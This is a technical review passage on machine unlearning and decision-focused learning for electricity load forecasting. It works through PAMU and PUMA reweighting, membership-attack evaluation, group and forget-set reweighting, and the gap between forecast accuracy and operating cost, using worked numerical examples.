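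### Choosing weights under two caps

PAMU chooses the weights that minimize the predicted test loss, subject to two limits on how far they can move from 1. With $N_R$ for the number of remaining samples, the problem is

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i w_i e_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N_R}\sum_i |w_i - 1| \le \lambda_1, \quad |w_i - 1| \le \lambda_\infty \text{ for every } i$$

The cap $\lambda_1$ limits the average change in weight, and $\lambda_\infty$ limits the change for any single sample. Setting either to zero keeps every weight at 1, which gives complete deletion.

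Sorting is enough to solve this linear program. The total weight change is limited to $\lambda_1 N_R$. Changing the weight of sample $i$ by one unit in the helpful direction lowers the predicted loss by $|e_i|$. The best plan is therefore to change each weight by the full $\lambda_\infty$ in its helpful direction, in descending order of $|e_i|$, until the total reaches the limit. At most one sample needs a partial change.

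Xu and Teng set $\lambda_\infty$ to 1, so the weights run from 0 to 2. The solution mostly drops or doubles the samples it reweights. With 10,000 remaining samples and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, it would drop or double 1,000 samples and leave the other 9,000 unchanged. Lowering $\lambda_\infty$ to 0.2 would spread the same total change over 5,000 samples, changing each weight by 20%. A value above 1 could make some weights negative, which would train the forecaster to do badly on those samples.

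Dropping a sample removes data that nobody asked to delete. This may be welcome for faulty records, and Xu and Teng point out that biased data still hidden in the remaining set would get less weight. But one customer's deletion request can also remove a second customer's readings from the training loss and double the influence of a third's.

In the ten-day example, all eight remaining days have effects of equal size, so sorting them doesn't determine which to change. With $\lambda_1 = 0.25$, the budget is 2 units. Doubling the weights of two high days makes the total weight of the high days equal to that of the low days again, which returns the forecast to 100 MW and the MSE to 104. Dropping two low days, or dropping one low day and doubling the weight of one high day, gives the same result. All three solutions undo the damage to the test score but leave the forecast 2.5 MW from the retrained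 one.

With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ the budget is 4 units, and the tied solutions no longer give the same forecast:

| Change to the remaining days | Forecast (MW) | Predicted MSE | Actual MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double three high days, drop one low day | 102.00 | 94 | 100.00 |
| Double two high days, drop two low days | 102.50 | 94 | 100.25 |
| Double one high day, drop three low days | 103.33 | 94 | 101.78 |
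| Drop four low days | 105.00 | 94 | 109.00 |

The best of these beats the original forecaster's MSE of 104, while the worst falls between that and the 120.25 that deletion gives without reweighting. The predicted MSE of 94 is impossible because no single forecast can get below 100 on these test days. The prediction is wrong partly because the calculation of the effects assumes that the curvature of the training loss stays fixed. Dropping days reduces the total weight, which lowers the curvature and lengthens the Newton step.

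Exact ties are unlikely with real data, but a small difference in estimated effect could lead the program to choose a solution whose actual result is much worse than the alternative's. In the example, requiring the weights to keep the same total would remove this source of error, and the program would select the 102.5 MW solution.

Even without ties, a large enough budget harms performance. At $\lambda_1 = 1$ the program drops all five low days and doubles all three high ones, and the forecast jumps to 110 MW. The predicted MSE is 74, but the actual MSE is 164. Only the choice of weights relies on the rough prediction. For the final update, Xu and Teng put the chosen weights back into the Hessian, which makes the update exact for a linear forecaster trained on squared error. An operator can therefore raise $\lambda_1$ in small steps, measure the actual test score after each one, and stop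 when it no longer improves.

Those measurements should use different days from the ones that determined the weights. Xu and Teng calculate the effects on the same test set they use to report their results, so their gains may partly come from fitting those days. In the example, a forecast of 102 MW is ideal for days of 92 and 112 MW. If demand then returned to 90 and 110 MW, that forecast's MSE would be 104, compared with 100 for the original.

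Any improvement over the original model should also be compared with what reweighting the full data could achieve. The operator could have forecast 102 MW without deleting anything, by giving one low day zero weight and one high day double weight in the full set of ten. The fall in MSE from 120.25 to 104 offsets the error added by the deletion, but the further fall to 100 comes from adapting to growth in demand.

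### When the method predicts no loss

PAMU can also completely miss a real drop in performance. Suppose the test days are 90 and 110 MW, like the training days. At the original forecast of 100 MW, their gradients are 20 and −20, which average to zero. Every remaining sample then has an estimated effect of zero, so the predicted change in test loss is zero whatever the weights are. But deletion raises the MSE from 100 to 106.25. The linear program does not help prevent this, because it scores all weights within the caps equally, including ones that would make the forecast worse.

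The problem arises because the original model is already at the minimum of the test loss, where the slope is zero and only the curvature matters. Models should often be close to this point, since training brings the test loss near its minimum if the test data resembles the training data and the operator scores both with the same loss. A forecaster trained on MSE but judged on another criterion is more likely to have a useful slope. In Xu and Teng's load-forecasting tests, the slopes were evidently large enough, since reweighting recovered the original scores.

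One way to avoid the problem is to delete first and calculate the effects afterwards. After deletion, the forecast is 97.5 MW and the test gradient is −5. A remaining low day now has an effect of 4.69 and a high day has an effect of −7.81, which also removes the tie. With $\lambda_1 = 0.25$, the program doubles the weights of two high days, and the forecast returns to 100 MW with an MSE of 100. For a linear forecaster, this takes little more computation than calculating the gradients a second time.

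### PUMA, the predecessor

Xu and Teng adapted their method from PUMA, which stands for "performance unchanged model augmentation". As the name suggests, Wu and colleagues designed it in 2022 to keep performance where it was. Let $C$ be the performance loss to protect and $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss on all the data. Each sample gets a score

$$\psi_i = \nabla C(\theta^o)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^o)$$

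which estimates how much the performance loss rises if the sample goes. PUMA then looks for changes $\delta_j$ in the weights of the remaining samples that cancel the loss from the deleted ones:

$$\text{minimize } \Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{remaining}} \delta_j \psi_j - \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{forget}} \psi_k\Big)^2 + \Omega(\delta)$$

The term $\Omega$ penalizes large changes and favours changing only a few samples. It serves the same purpose as the two caps in PAMU, but as a penalty rather than a fixed limit. Because PUMA squares the gap, it penalizes improvements in performance as much as declines. Xu and Teng dropped the square so that PAMU could improve on the original model.

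The parameters then move by

$$\theta^u - \theta^o = \eta\,H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{forget}} \nabla \ell_k(\theta^o) - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{remaining}} \delta_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta^o)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Wu and colleagues found that values between 0.01 and 0.1 often worked well. Larger values made a membership attack less successful but hurt accuracy more.

The amount of deletion a given $\eta$ represents is hard to determine because the formula averages the Hessian over the training set but sums the gradients. In the ten-day example, the average Hessian is 2 and the deleted days' gradients sum to −40. Without reweighting, $\eta = 0.1$ gives a step of −2 MW, which is the full influence-function step. In general, the full step requires $\eta = 1/N$ for $N$ training samples, so the same $\eta$ gives a different fraction of it on datasets of different sizes.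 Operators would have to tune $\eta$, and a value that gives good accuracy may not give complete deletion.

Wu and colleagues tested PUMA on two synthetic datasets (Radial and Rectangular), two small tables of credit and medical records, and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. These are the average test accuracies, in per cent, when the deleted samples were spread at random over the training batches:

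| Dataset | Original | Retrained, 20% deleted | PUMA, 20% deleted | Retrained, 80% deleted | PUMA, 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | 95.89 | 93.97 | 72.44 | 66.51 | 76.02 |
| Rectangular | 65.00 | 64.70 | 59.90 | 58.65 | 64.80 |
| German credit | 75.16 | 74.88 | 70.96 | 70.00 | 74.28 |
| Breast cancer | 96.00 | 95.82 | 95.08 | 95.20 | 95.54 |
| MNIST | 97.99 | 97.72 | 97.42 | 93.98 | 97.61 |

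Wu and colleagues conclude that PUMA preserves performance best of all the methods they compared, which holds for the largest deletions. But with 20% of the data deleted, retraining was more accurate on all five datasets, by more than 21 points on Radial. Most operators will delete far less than 80% of their data, so the 20% results matter more to them.

Oddly, PUMA was also more accurate on every dataset after deleting 80% of the data than after deleting 20%. This may be because it uses the full-data Hessian, which makes its step fall further short of retraining as the deletion grows. If the operator deletes eight of the ten days and keeps only two 110 MW days, the step moves the forecast from 100 to 102 MW, whereas retraining would give 110 MW. PUMA's high accuracy after large deletions may therefore reflect incomplete deletion, so it is weak evidence that reweighting protected performance.

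The zero-slope problem applies to these experiments too. Wu and colleagues measured performance with the training loss on the training set. For a fully trained model, the gradient of that loss is zero, so every score $\psi_i$ is zero and PUMA has no basis for reweighting the remaining data. Networks usually stop training before they reach an exact minimum, so the actual scores were probably not all zero, but any signal in them came from unfinished training. An experiment without the reweighting step would have shown how much that step contributed.

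### Why PUMA's membership scores do not prove forgetting

Wu and colleagues also ran a membership attack and reported the share of deleted samples it identified as training data, treating a lower share as better removal. For MNIST with random deletion, the share was 72% after PUMA and 100% after retraining. On the credit records, it was 2.22% after PUMA and 84.44% after retraining.

A retrained model has never trained on the deleted digits, so an attack that labels all of them as training data is wrong every time. Wu and colleagues explain that a good classifier recognizes a new digit with high confidence if it has learned from similar ones, and the attack treats that confidence as a sign of membership. They had tried to reduce the effect by grouping similar images within each class and deleting a whole group at once, but the retrained MNIST models still scored 100% on the attack.

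A low score therefore shows that the model has become unsure about the deleted samples, not that it behaves as if it had never trained on them. If retraining gives 100%, complete deletion should also give about 100%. A score near zero is then a sign of overshooting, which can make the deleted samples easier to detect. The missing control is the share of ordinary test images that the attack labels as training data.

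Other results from the same experiment also suggest that the score measures something other than forgetting. PUMA scored 0% on MNIST when the deleted images were grouped in a few training batches and 72% when they were spread out, although PUMA doesn't use the batches. Amnesiac machine learning subtracts the parameter updates recorded for the affected batches. It reduced MNIST accuracy to about 10%, which is no better than guessing, but the attack still identified all the deleted images as training data.

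In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues used PUMA to delete handwritten 4s in a particular style. The original model had recognized them with full confidence. The updated model misclassified them but still recognized other 4s. They present this as successful removal, but it could equally be overshooting. Some errors would be natural after removing a whole style of writing, and only a model retrained without it could show how many.

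Later work has moved toward using retrained models as the standard for such attacks. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) uses a retrained model's response to a class it has never seen to build an attack that exposes weaknesses in existing methods. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) argues that even retraining falls short, because similar samples left in the training data preserve the deleted sample's influence. This seems too strict for a customer's deletion request. What a model learns from one household's readings doesn't become another household's data just because the two have similar habits.

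### Reweighting to protect groups

PUMA and PAMU both try to preserve average performance, so they can make predictions worse for a small group if that improves the average. For example, giving a holiday in the training data more weight might reduce the error on other holidays but slightly raise it on hundreds of ordinary test days. If the overall error rises, PAMU could drop that holiday. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) makes a similar criticism of evaluations that average over the whole remaining set, because performance tends to suffer on the samples most closely tied to the forget set.

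De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when most deletion requests come from one group. They deleted growing shares of the images of blond men and non-blonde women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men fell from 0.8% of the training set to 0.1%, and accuracy on them dropped by about 20 points. Non-blonde women fell from 44% to 7%, but accuracy on them dropped only mildly. Retraining also caused this kind of loss, so it comes partly from losing the data, not only from approximate methods.

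Their remedy is to retrain with weights that restore each group's original share of the training data. A remaining sample in group $g$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\text{number of group } g \text{ samples before deletion}}{\text{number of group } g \text{ samples after deletion}}$$

In the ten-day example, the high days fall from five to three, so giving each remaining high day a weight of 5/3 and keeping each low day at 1 returns the forecast to 100 MW. The total change in weight is 2 units, the same as PAMU's with $\lambda_1 = 0.25$. But this method needs no test data or gradients, so it gives the same result when the test days are 90 and 110 MW and PAMU predicts no loss.

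On CelebA, De Min and colleagues measured a gap of 6.2 points between the group accuracies of the original and retrained models, and reweighting reduced it to 0.7. An established method that focuses on the worst-performing group changed the group accuracies so much that the gap was 22.5 points. De Min and colleagues also developed an approximate method for operators who can't retrain. It weakens the link between the network's internal features and the group labels of the deleted samples, and applies the same reweighting to the remaining data.

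Reweighting is an attractive alternative to PAMU for a load forecaster when the forget set is mostly one recognizable type of day, such as holidays or cold spells. But the operator has to know the groups in advance, and weights can't replace lost information. If 90% of a group's samples are removed, each remaining sample counts ten times as much, and so does any error in it.

### Reweighting the forget set

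Other recent methods put weights on the deleted samples instead. Most of them raise the loss on the forget set in many small steps, using the weights to control how strongly they do so for each sample. These weights mainly affect how evenly a model forgets, whereas PAMU's weights are meant to compensate for lost performance.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, consider "long-tailed" forget sets, in which a few classes supply most of the deleted samples and many others supply only a few each. Someone closing a shopping account, for example, will have bought mostly a few kinds of product. They found that existing methods tend to forget too little of the common classes and too much of the rare ones. FaLW adjusts for this by comparing the model's confidence in each deleted sample, $p_i$, with its confidence in held-out samples of the same class, which have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation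 $\sigma_c$:

$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad w_i = 1 + \text{sign}(z_i)\,\tanh(|z_i|)^{1/B_c}$$

The tanh function compresses the size of the gap to between 0 and 1, so the weights run from 0 to 2, the same range as in PAMU. A sample the model still fits too well gets a weight near 2, and one it has forgotten too thoroughly gets a weight near 0. The balance factor $B_c$ makes the weights react more strongly for rare classes. It is the average number of deleted samples per class divided by the number deleted from class $c$, with this ratio raised to a power the user chooses.

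Suppose the average is 100 deleted samples per class, the power is 1, and a sample's confidence is one standard deviation too high. The sample's weight is 1.34 if its class has 400 deleted samples and 1.93 if its class has only 25. A sample at the target still has a weight of 1, so FaLW continues training the model to forget it. FaLW relies on the falling weight and continued training on the remaining set to keep the sample's confidence from dropping far below the target.

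Yu and colleagues deleted 30% of CIFAR-100 with seven degrees of imbalance. FaLW's average gap from the retrained model ranged from 0.68 to 1.30 points, compared with 1.19 to 2.29 for a leading earlier method. The improvement is consistent, but rare classes remain a problem. In the most unbalanced case, FaLW's accuracy on the whole forget set differed from the retrained model's by 1.14 points, but its accuracy on the rare classes was 13.04 points too low, or 18.76 without the balance factor. A load forecaster could use the same idea by sorting days into types and comparing errors instead of confidences.

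*LoReUn* (2025) sets the weight of each deleted sample from its loss, either once at the start or again at every step, and leaves the loss on the remaining set unweighted. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) weight individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. They compare two rules, one giving more weight to tokens that the model still finds likely and the other to tokens that carry the meaning, which they labelled by hand. Multiplying the two weights worked best for keeping other knowledge. On Llama 2 7B, the combined weights scored 0.428 on retained text, compared with 0.386 and 0.408 for the separate rules. On deleted text, where lower is better, they scored 0.065, between the separate rules' scores of 0.057 and 0.092.

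Weights on the forget set can also protect performance directly, by removing useful samples only partly. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) estimates how much each deleted sample helps the model and uses the result in a Newton update. It removes harmful samples fully and helpful ones partly, and gives samples with no effect on performance a weight of zero. If the ten-day operator removed only half the weight of each deleted day, the forecast would be 98.9 MW instead of 97.5.

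He and colleagues report better accuracy than retraining, which is unsurprising because their method keeps part of the most useful deleted data. The method is poorly suited to privacy requests because the more useful a customer's records are, the less of their influence the operator removes. Even a record with no effect on accuracy can leave a trace in the parameters. He and colleagues add noise to obtain an (ε, δ) guarantee, but the noise must hide the influence they deliberately left in place.

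Partial removal makes more sense for bad records, where nobody has a right to complete deletion. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, limit their method to such purposes, mainly making models fairer or more robust to small malicious changes in their inputs. The method can reweight every training sample, without dividing the data into a forget set and a remaining set. Like PAMU, it uses influence functions to estimate each sample's effect on the chosen measure. It also requires that the predicted validation loss not rise, and limits the predicted correction so that the model doesn't end up with the opposite bias.

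Qiao and colleagues penalize the sum of the squared changes in weight instead of setting hard caps. When neither of the other limits applies, each weight changes in proportion to the sample's effect, so the method adjusts many samples slightly, whereas PAMU drops or doubles a few. In the ten-day example, this penalty would break the tie at $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ by giving every low day a weight of 0.5 and every high day a weight of 1.5. The forecast would be 102.86 MW and the MSE 100.73, slightly worse than the best of the tied solutions but far better than the worst.

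Their tests also show that removing a sample can affect fairness, robustness and ordinary test loss differently. They removed samples one at a time from a dataset of census records and recorded how each removal changed the three measures. The rank correlation with changes in test loss was only −0.11 for changes in fairness and −0.16 for changes in robustness. Weights that protect one measure may therefore not help the others, or may make them worse.

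## Why a more accurate forecast can produce a worse decision

Reweighting can hold a forecaster's MSE steady, but MSE doesn't measure what a grid operator pays for power. Suppose each megawatt of shortage costs the operator 10, because it has to buy emergency power or cut customers off, and each megawatt of surplus costs 1. Demand is 90 MW on half the test days and 110 MW on the other half. Scheduling the original forecast of 100 MW leaves a surplus of 10 MW on the low days and a shortage of 10 MW on the high days, so the average cost is (10 × 1 + 10 × 10) / 2 = 55.

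Deleting two high days from the training data lowers the forecast to 97.5 MW, and deleting two low days instead raises it to 102.5 MW:

| Days deleted | Forecast (MW) | MSE | MAPE (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 10.10 | 55 |
| Two high days | 97.5 | 106.25 | 9.85 | 66.25 |
| Two low days | 102.5 | 106.25 | 10.35 | 43.75 |

Both deletions raise the MSE by the same amount, but one raises the cost by about 20% and the other lowers it by about 20%. MAPE ranks the three forecasts in exactly the wrong order. An operator that used reweighting to protect MSE would return the forecast to 100 MW in both cases. After the deletion of the low days, this would lower the MSE but raise the cost from 43.75 to 55.

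### Decision loss

Write $C(w, y)$ for the cost of a schedule $w$ when demand turns out to be $y$, and $w^*(\hat{y})$ for the schedule that would be cheapest if the forecast $\hat{y}$ were right. The decision loss is

$$\ell(\hat{y}, y) = C(w^*(\hat{y}), y) - C(w^*(y), y)$$

This is the extra cost of planning with the forecast instead of the true demand, and many papers call it regret. In the example, the operator schedules the forecast amount, and a perfect schedule has no shortage or surplus, so the costs in the table are average decision losses. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so decision loss and total cost rank forecasters in the same order.

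Operators usually train a forecaster on a statistical criterion and then give its forecasts to a scheduling program. Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecaster on the loss from the decisions its forecasts lead to. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) reviews the theory, most of which concerns linear problems such as choosing the cheapest route through a network.

### Unequal costs call for a quantile

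Training on squared error pushes the forecast toward mean demand. If demand $D$ is uncertain and the forecast is $q$, the slope of the expected squared error with respect to $q$ is $2(q - E[D])$, which is zero only when $q$ equals the mean. Squared error penalizes a forecast that is 10 MW too high as much as one that is 10 MW too low.

Suppose instead that each megawatt of shortage costs $a$ and each megawatt of surplus costs $b$. The expected cost of scheduling $q$ is

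$$K(q) = a\,E[\max(D - q, 0)] + b\,E[\max(q - D, 0)]$$

Now consider scheduling slightly more. If demand turns out higher than $q$, each extra megawatt avoids a shortage and saves $a$. If demand turns out lower, the extra megawatt is wasted and costs $b$. With $F(q)$ for the probability that demand is at most $q$, the slope of the expected cost is

$$K'(q) = b\,F(q) - a\,(1 - F(q))$$

Setting this to zero gives the cheapest schedule:

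$$F(q^*) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

This is the standard solution to the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to buy before knowing how many will sell. With costs of 10 and 1, the operator should schedule enough to cover demand on 10/11 of days, or about 91%. If the costs were equal, the operator should schedule the median demand.

On the test days, any schedule from 90 MW up to just under 110 MW meets demand on only half the days, so the forecast with the lowest cost is 110 MW. Its MSE is 200, twice that of the original forecast, but its cost is 10 instead of 55. A similar gap appears if demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW. The best schedule is then about 113 MW, which costs 18 on average, compared with 44 for scheduling the mean.

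Forecasting too high can cost more than forecasting too low. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) estimates from California market prices that forecasting a megawatt too little costs 0.78 times as much as forecasting a megawatt too much, which puts the best forecast at about the 44th percentile. That ratio reverses the effects of the two deletions. Deleting the high days would lower the cost slightly, from 8.90 to 8.63, and deleting the low days would raise it to 9.18. Market prices may leave out much of the harm of a blackout, so an operator might reasonably use a higher ratio, but it has to choose one before it can tell which deletion is harmful.

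### Decisions that change only at a threshold

Suppose the operator has to decide a day ahead whether to start an extra generator, which it needs only if demand exceeds 105 MW. If the forecast is 90 MW and demand is 70 MW, the error is 20 MW but does no harm, because the operator correctly leaves the generator off. If the forecast is 104 MW and demand is 106 MW, the error is only 2 MW, but the operator leaves the generator off when it is needed. MSE weights the 20 MW error 100 times as heavily as the 2 MW error.

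The same happens in linear problems where the forecast is a list of prices. A cheapest plan always lies at a corner of the set of possible plans, and small changes in the prices usually leave the same corner cheapest. The possible price forecasts therefore fall into regions, each with one best plan. Nguyen, Gust and Le (2026), in *PolyStepOR*, point out that a small error near a boundary can be expensive, even though a large error within a region changes nothing. Doubling every predicted price also leaves the same plan cheapest, so a forecast of twice the true prices causes no decision loss.

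Training is difficult because the decision loss is constant within each of these regions, so its slope is zero, and it jumps at the boundaries. Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, note that the usual training methods fail here because they follow the slope downhill. They smooth the decision problem slightly so that the plan shifts gradually as the prices change. Xu and Teng's reweighting also needs a slope, which they get by differentiating through the dispatch calculation.

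### When the model is too simple

When a model can't fit the data everywhere, the training criterion determines where its errors fall. Liu illustrates this with a choice between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature $x$, such as the weather. The right choice switches at about $x = 1$. A straight line fitted by least squares describes the costs fairly well overall, but it puts the switch at $x = 4$, so it gives the wrong route for values of $x$ between the two switch points. Another line fits the costs much worse but puts the switch in the right place, and its decisions are nearly optimal.

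A version with five observations shows what this means for deletion. The uncertain route costs 3.5 at $x = 0$ and 0.5 everywhere else:

| $x$ | Actual cost | Line fitted to all five | Line after deleting the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −8.5 |

The line fitted to all five observations predicts a cost above 1 at $x = 2$ and $x = 4$, so the traveller takes the fixed route and incurs a cost of 1 instead of 0.5. The average decision loss is 0.2. Deleting the last three observations raises the MSE over all five points from 0.72 to 25.2, but reduces the decision loss to zero. The choice depends only on whether the predicted cost is below 1, so even an absurd prediction of −8.5 leads to the right route.

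Deleting only the first observation flattens the line at 0.5 and raises the MSE to 1.8. But the traveller now takes the uncertain route at $x = 0$, which costs 3.5 instead of 1, so the average decision loss rises to 0.5. This deletion raises the MSE far less than the other one does, yet it is the only one of the two that increases the decision loss.

A more flexible curve would fit all five observations exactly, so accuracy and decision quality would no longer conflict. The ten-day forecaster is also too simple, because it has to give one number for two kinds of day. If it could identify high days in advance, it would correctly forecast 90 MW on low days and 110 MW on high days, and there would be no shortage or surplus costs, whatever their ratio. Deleting two of the high days would not change its forecasts, because the other three have the same demand.

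*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on decision error has an advantage when the model cannot represent the true pattern, while traditional fitting can do better when the model nearly can. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) found a similar result when it compared two decision-focused methods on simulated transport problems. Only one of the methods was trained on the cautious decision rule that both would use in practice. When the true pattern was nonlinear, that method made better decisions from less accurate predictions. When the pattern was linear, and the models could represent it, the two methods did about equally well on the smaller problems.

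### Uncertain prices and uncertain demand

Forecasting prices is easier than forecasting demand in one important respect. Suppose the operator has to commit today to buying tomorrow's power from generator A at 50 per megawatt-hour, or from generator B, whose price will be 40 or 80 with equal probability. B's expected price is 60, so A is the better choice, and nothing else about B's price matters. If $c$ is the list of prices and $w$ the amounts bought, then

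$$E[c \cdot w] = E[c] \cdot w$$

The mean price is therefore exactly what the operator needs, and it is also what training on squared error aims at.

Demand is a constraint in the problem because supply has to cover it. A schedule of 100 MW covers the average demand but falls short on every 110 MW day. Using the mean also underestimates the plan's cost. If demand were always 100 MW, scheduling 100 MW would have no shortage or surplus cost, but over the real days it costs 55. Liu explains that the cost of correcting a schedule is a convex function of demand, so the average cost is at least as high as the cost at average demand.

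When only one quantity is uncertain, forecasting the right quantile leads to the best decision. This approach may not work when several quantities are uncertain. Liu reports counterexamples with several products in which no single set of forecast numbers leads to the best decision, so the planner needs the whole probability distribution. A grid operator could face the same difficulty when several regions share generators, because the right reserve for one region depends on how likely the others are to be short at the same time.

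The mean price is also not enough if the operator can wait to see B's price before choosing between A and B. The operator would then pay 40 half the time and 50 the other half, an average of 45. Keeping B available is therefore worth up to 5 per megawatt-hour, even though B costs more than A on average. An operator who had only a forecast of B's mean price would see no value in keeping it available.

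Nguyen and colleagues measured how much errors in a predicted constraint can matter in a knapsack problem, where the planner picks the most valuable items that fit within a limited capacity. The model predicted the capacity, and the planner paid a penalty for correcting a selection that didn't fit. At the lowest penalty, the average relative decision loss was 0.56 for a model trained on mean squared error (MSE) and 0.30 for one trained on the realized cost. At four times that penalty, the losses were 2.52 and 0.48. Training on MSE did not account for the penalty, so that model's loss rose almost in proportion to the penalty.

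### Two comparisons on power systems

Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, modelled a small grid in Milan with solar panels, a battery and car chargers. The operator fixes the battery's schedule a day ahead, using forecasts of load and solar output. The next day it can trade power only up to the limit of its grid connection. Any load it can't serve costs a penalty of €4 per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average purchase price of €0.23. One pair of forecasters trained on MSE throughout. The other started with MSE and then trained on the operating cost. These are the results over 64 test days, with the mean absolute error of the load forecast:

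| Grid limit | Trained on | Load error (kW) | Unserved load (kWh) | Total cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW | MSE | 1.945 | 20.4 | 1,886.66 |
| 40 kW | Operating cost | 2.408 | 0.0 | 1,815.26 |
| 18 kW | MSE | 1.945 | 279.4 | 2,859.49 |
| 18 kW | Operating cost | 2.101 | 33.5 | 1,984.47 |

With the 40 kW connection, the cost-trained load forecasts were 24% less accurate, but the total cost was 3.78% lower. With the 18 kW connection, the saving was 30.60%. The tighter limit mainly made forecast errors harder to correct. With perfect forecasts, it would have raised the total cost only from €1,754.52 to €1,771.68.

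With the larger connection, the cost-trained forecasts were cheaper on only 37.5% of days. They cost a little more on most days but avoided a few very expensive ones. The avoided penalties were worth about €81, more than the total saving of €71, so other costs must have risen by about €10. The result therefore depends on how heavily the operator penalizes unserved load. But with either connection, if both schedules stayed the same, the cost-trained one would still be cheaper at any penalty above about €0.50 per kilowatt-hour.

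Saleptsis and colleagues compared cost training only with MSE training. A forecaster trained to predict a suitably high quantile of load might have achieved much of the same saving more simply. The researchers also trained each forecaster as if the quantity predicted by the other were known perfectly, and did not let the operator revise the battery schedule during the day. Allowing revisions would probably reduce the advantage of cost training, as the larger grid connection did.

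The gains were smaller in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (Manoharan, 2026), which used public data from European grids. The forecaster predicts renewable output one hour ahead. Each unit of scheduled output that fails to arrive costs 80, and each unexpected unit costs 5. Across four German zones, training the forecaster to reduce cost lowered the total by 2.82%, even though its forecasts were 18.5% worse on the energy score, which measures accuracy for several uncertain quantities at once. In another test, Manoharan added the energy score to the cost-based training and gradually increased its weight. The score improved by 12%, but the cost changed by less than 0.1%. That test used a single random seed, so the result is only suggestive.

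Manoharan always set the schedule one standard deviation below the mean forecast, whatever the costs of error. An operator with the accuracy-trained forecaster could have adjusted that margin to suit the costs, so some of the 2.82% gain may come from a badly chosen margin rather than the training. Making the costs more asymmetric also didn't always increase the gain. On a larger grid covering nine countries, doubling the shortage price reduced it from 3.31% to 2.76%.

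A decision-based criterion can also be combined with a statistical one. *Value-Oriented Data-Driven Approach for Electrical Load Forecasting* (Zhong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) forecasts load to schedule electric cars that can feed power back to the grid. Its training loss is based on how forecast errors affect charging. This loss led to better schedules than mean squared error (MSE) did, both when used alone and when mixed with MSE.

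### When accuracy is still a good guide

Perfect predictions would give optimal decisions, as Capitaine and colleagues note, and in linear problems with uncertain prices nearly perfect predictions give nearly optimal ones. Write $\hat{c}$ for the predicted prices and $c$ for the true ones. The decision loss is

$$c \cdot (w^*(\hat{c}) - w^*(c)) = (c - \hat{c}) \cdot (w^*(\hat{c}) - w^*(c)) + \hat{c} \cdot (w^*(\hat{c}) - w^*(c))$$

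The last term is never positive, because $w^*(\hat{c})$ is the cheapest plan at the predicted prices. The decision loss is therefore at most the size of the price error times the size of the change in plan, and that change can't be larger than the greatest distance between any two possible plans.

For example, suppose the operator needs 100 MWh, and the true price per MWh is 50 from generator A and 60 from generator B. The forecaster predicts 58 for A and 55 for B, so the operator buys from B and pays 100 × 10 = 1,000 more than it would have paid A. The bound from the first term is 100 × 8 + 100 × 5 = 1,300. If both price errors shrank to a tenth, the bound would fall to 130, but the actual decision loss would be zero because the operator would choose A.

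The shortage example has a similar bound. A forecast that is wrong by $e$ megawatts costs at most $10e$, so reducing the errors far enough must eventually reduce the cost. But the bound does not determine which of two imperfect forecasts costs less. The forecasts of 97.5 and 102.5 MW both have an average absolute error of 10 MW, and therefore a bound of 100, yet their actual costs differ by more than 20.

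Forecast accuracy often matters a great deal up to a point and very little after it. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) tested price forecasts for operating a battery. Operating it on the assumption that prices would stay the same earned 32.8% of what perfect forecasts would have allowed. Using a machine-learning forecast earned 99.2%, which left almost nothing to gain from further accuracy. An operator with a poor forecaster should probably make it more accurate before worrying about the decision loss.

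Training on decision loss also discards information. A day's prices show how far off a forecast was, but the decision loss may show only whether the operator chose the right generator. Liu says this helps when a model is too simple to represent the true pattern, because it focuses training on what matters for the decision, but it can slow learning when the model can represent that pattern. MSE training can be competitive even when the constraints are uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues predicted the metal content of ore for a brass factory, 53.2% of the purchases based on MSE training failed to meet the factory's requirements, compared with 55.5% for their own method. Among the purchases that met the requirements, the decision loss was 0.169 for MSE and 0.154 for their method.

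Decision-trained forecasts may also stop being believable estimates of what they predict. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, found that several decision-focused methods produced predictions distributed very differently from the true values, and they warn that the problem is worse with little data. They keep an existing forecaster and train only a correction, which multiplies each forecast by a factor between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the correction could raise the 100 MW forecast to at most 105 MW. In the shortage example, that would reduce the cost from 55 to 32.5, about half of the possible saving, and 105 MW would still be a believable estimate of demand.

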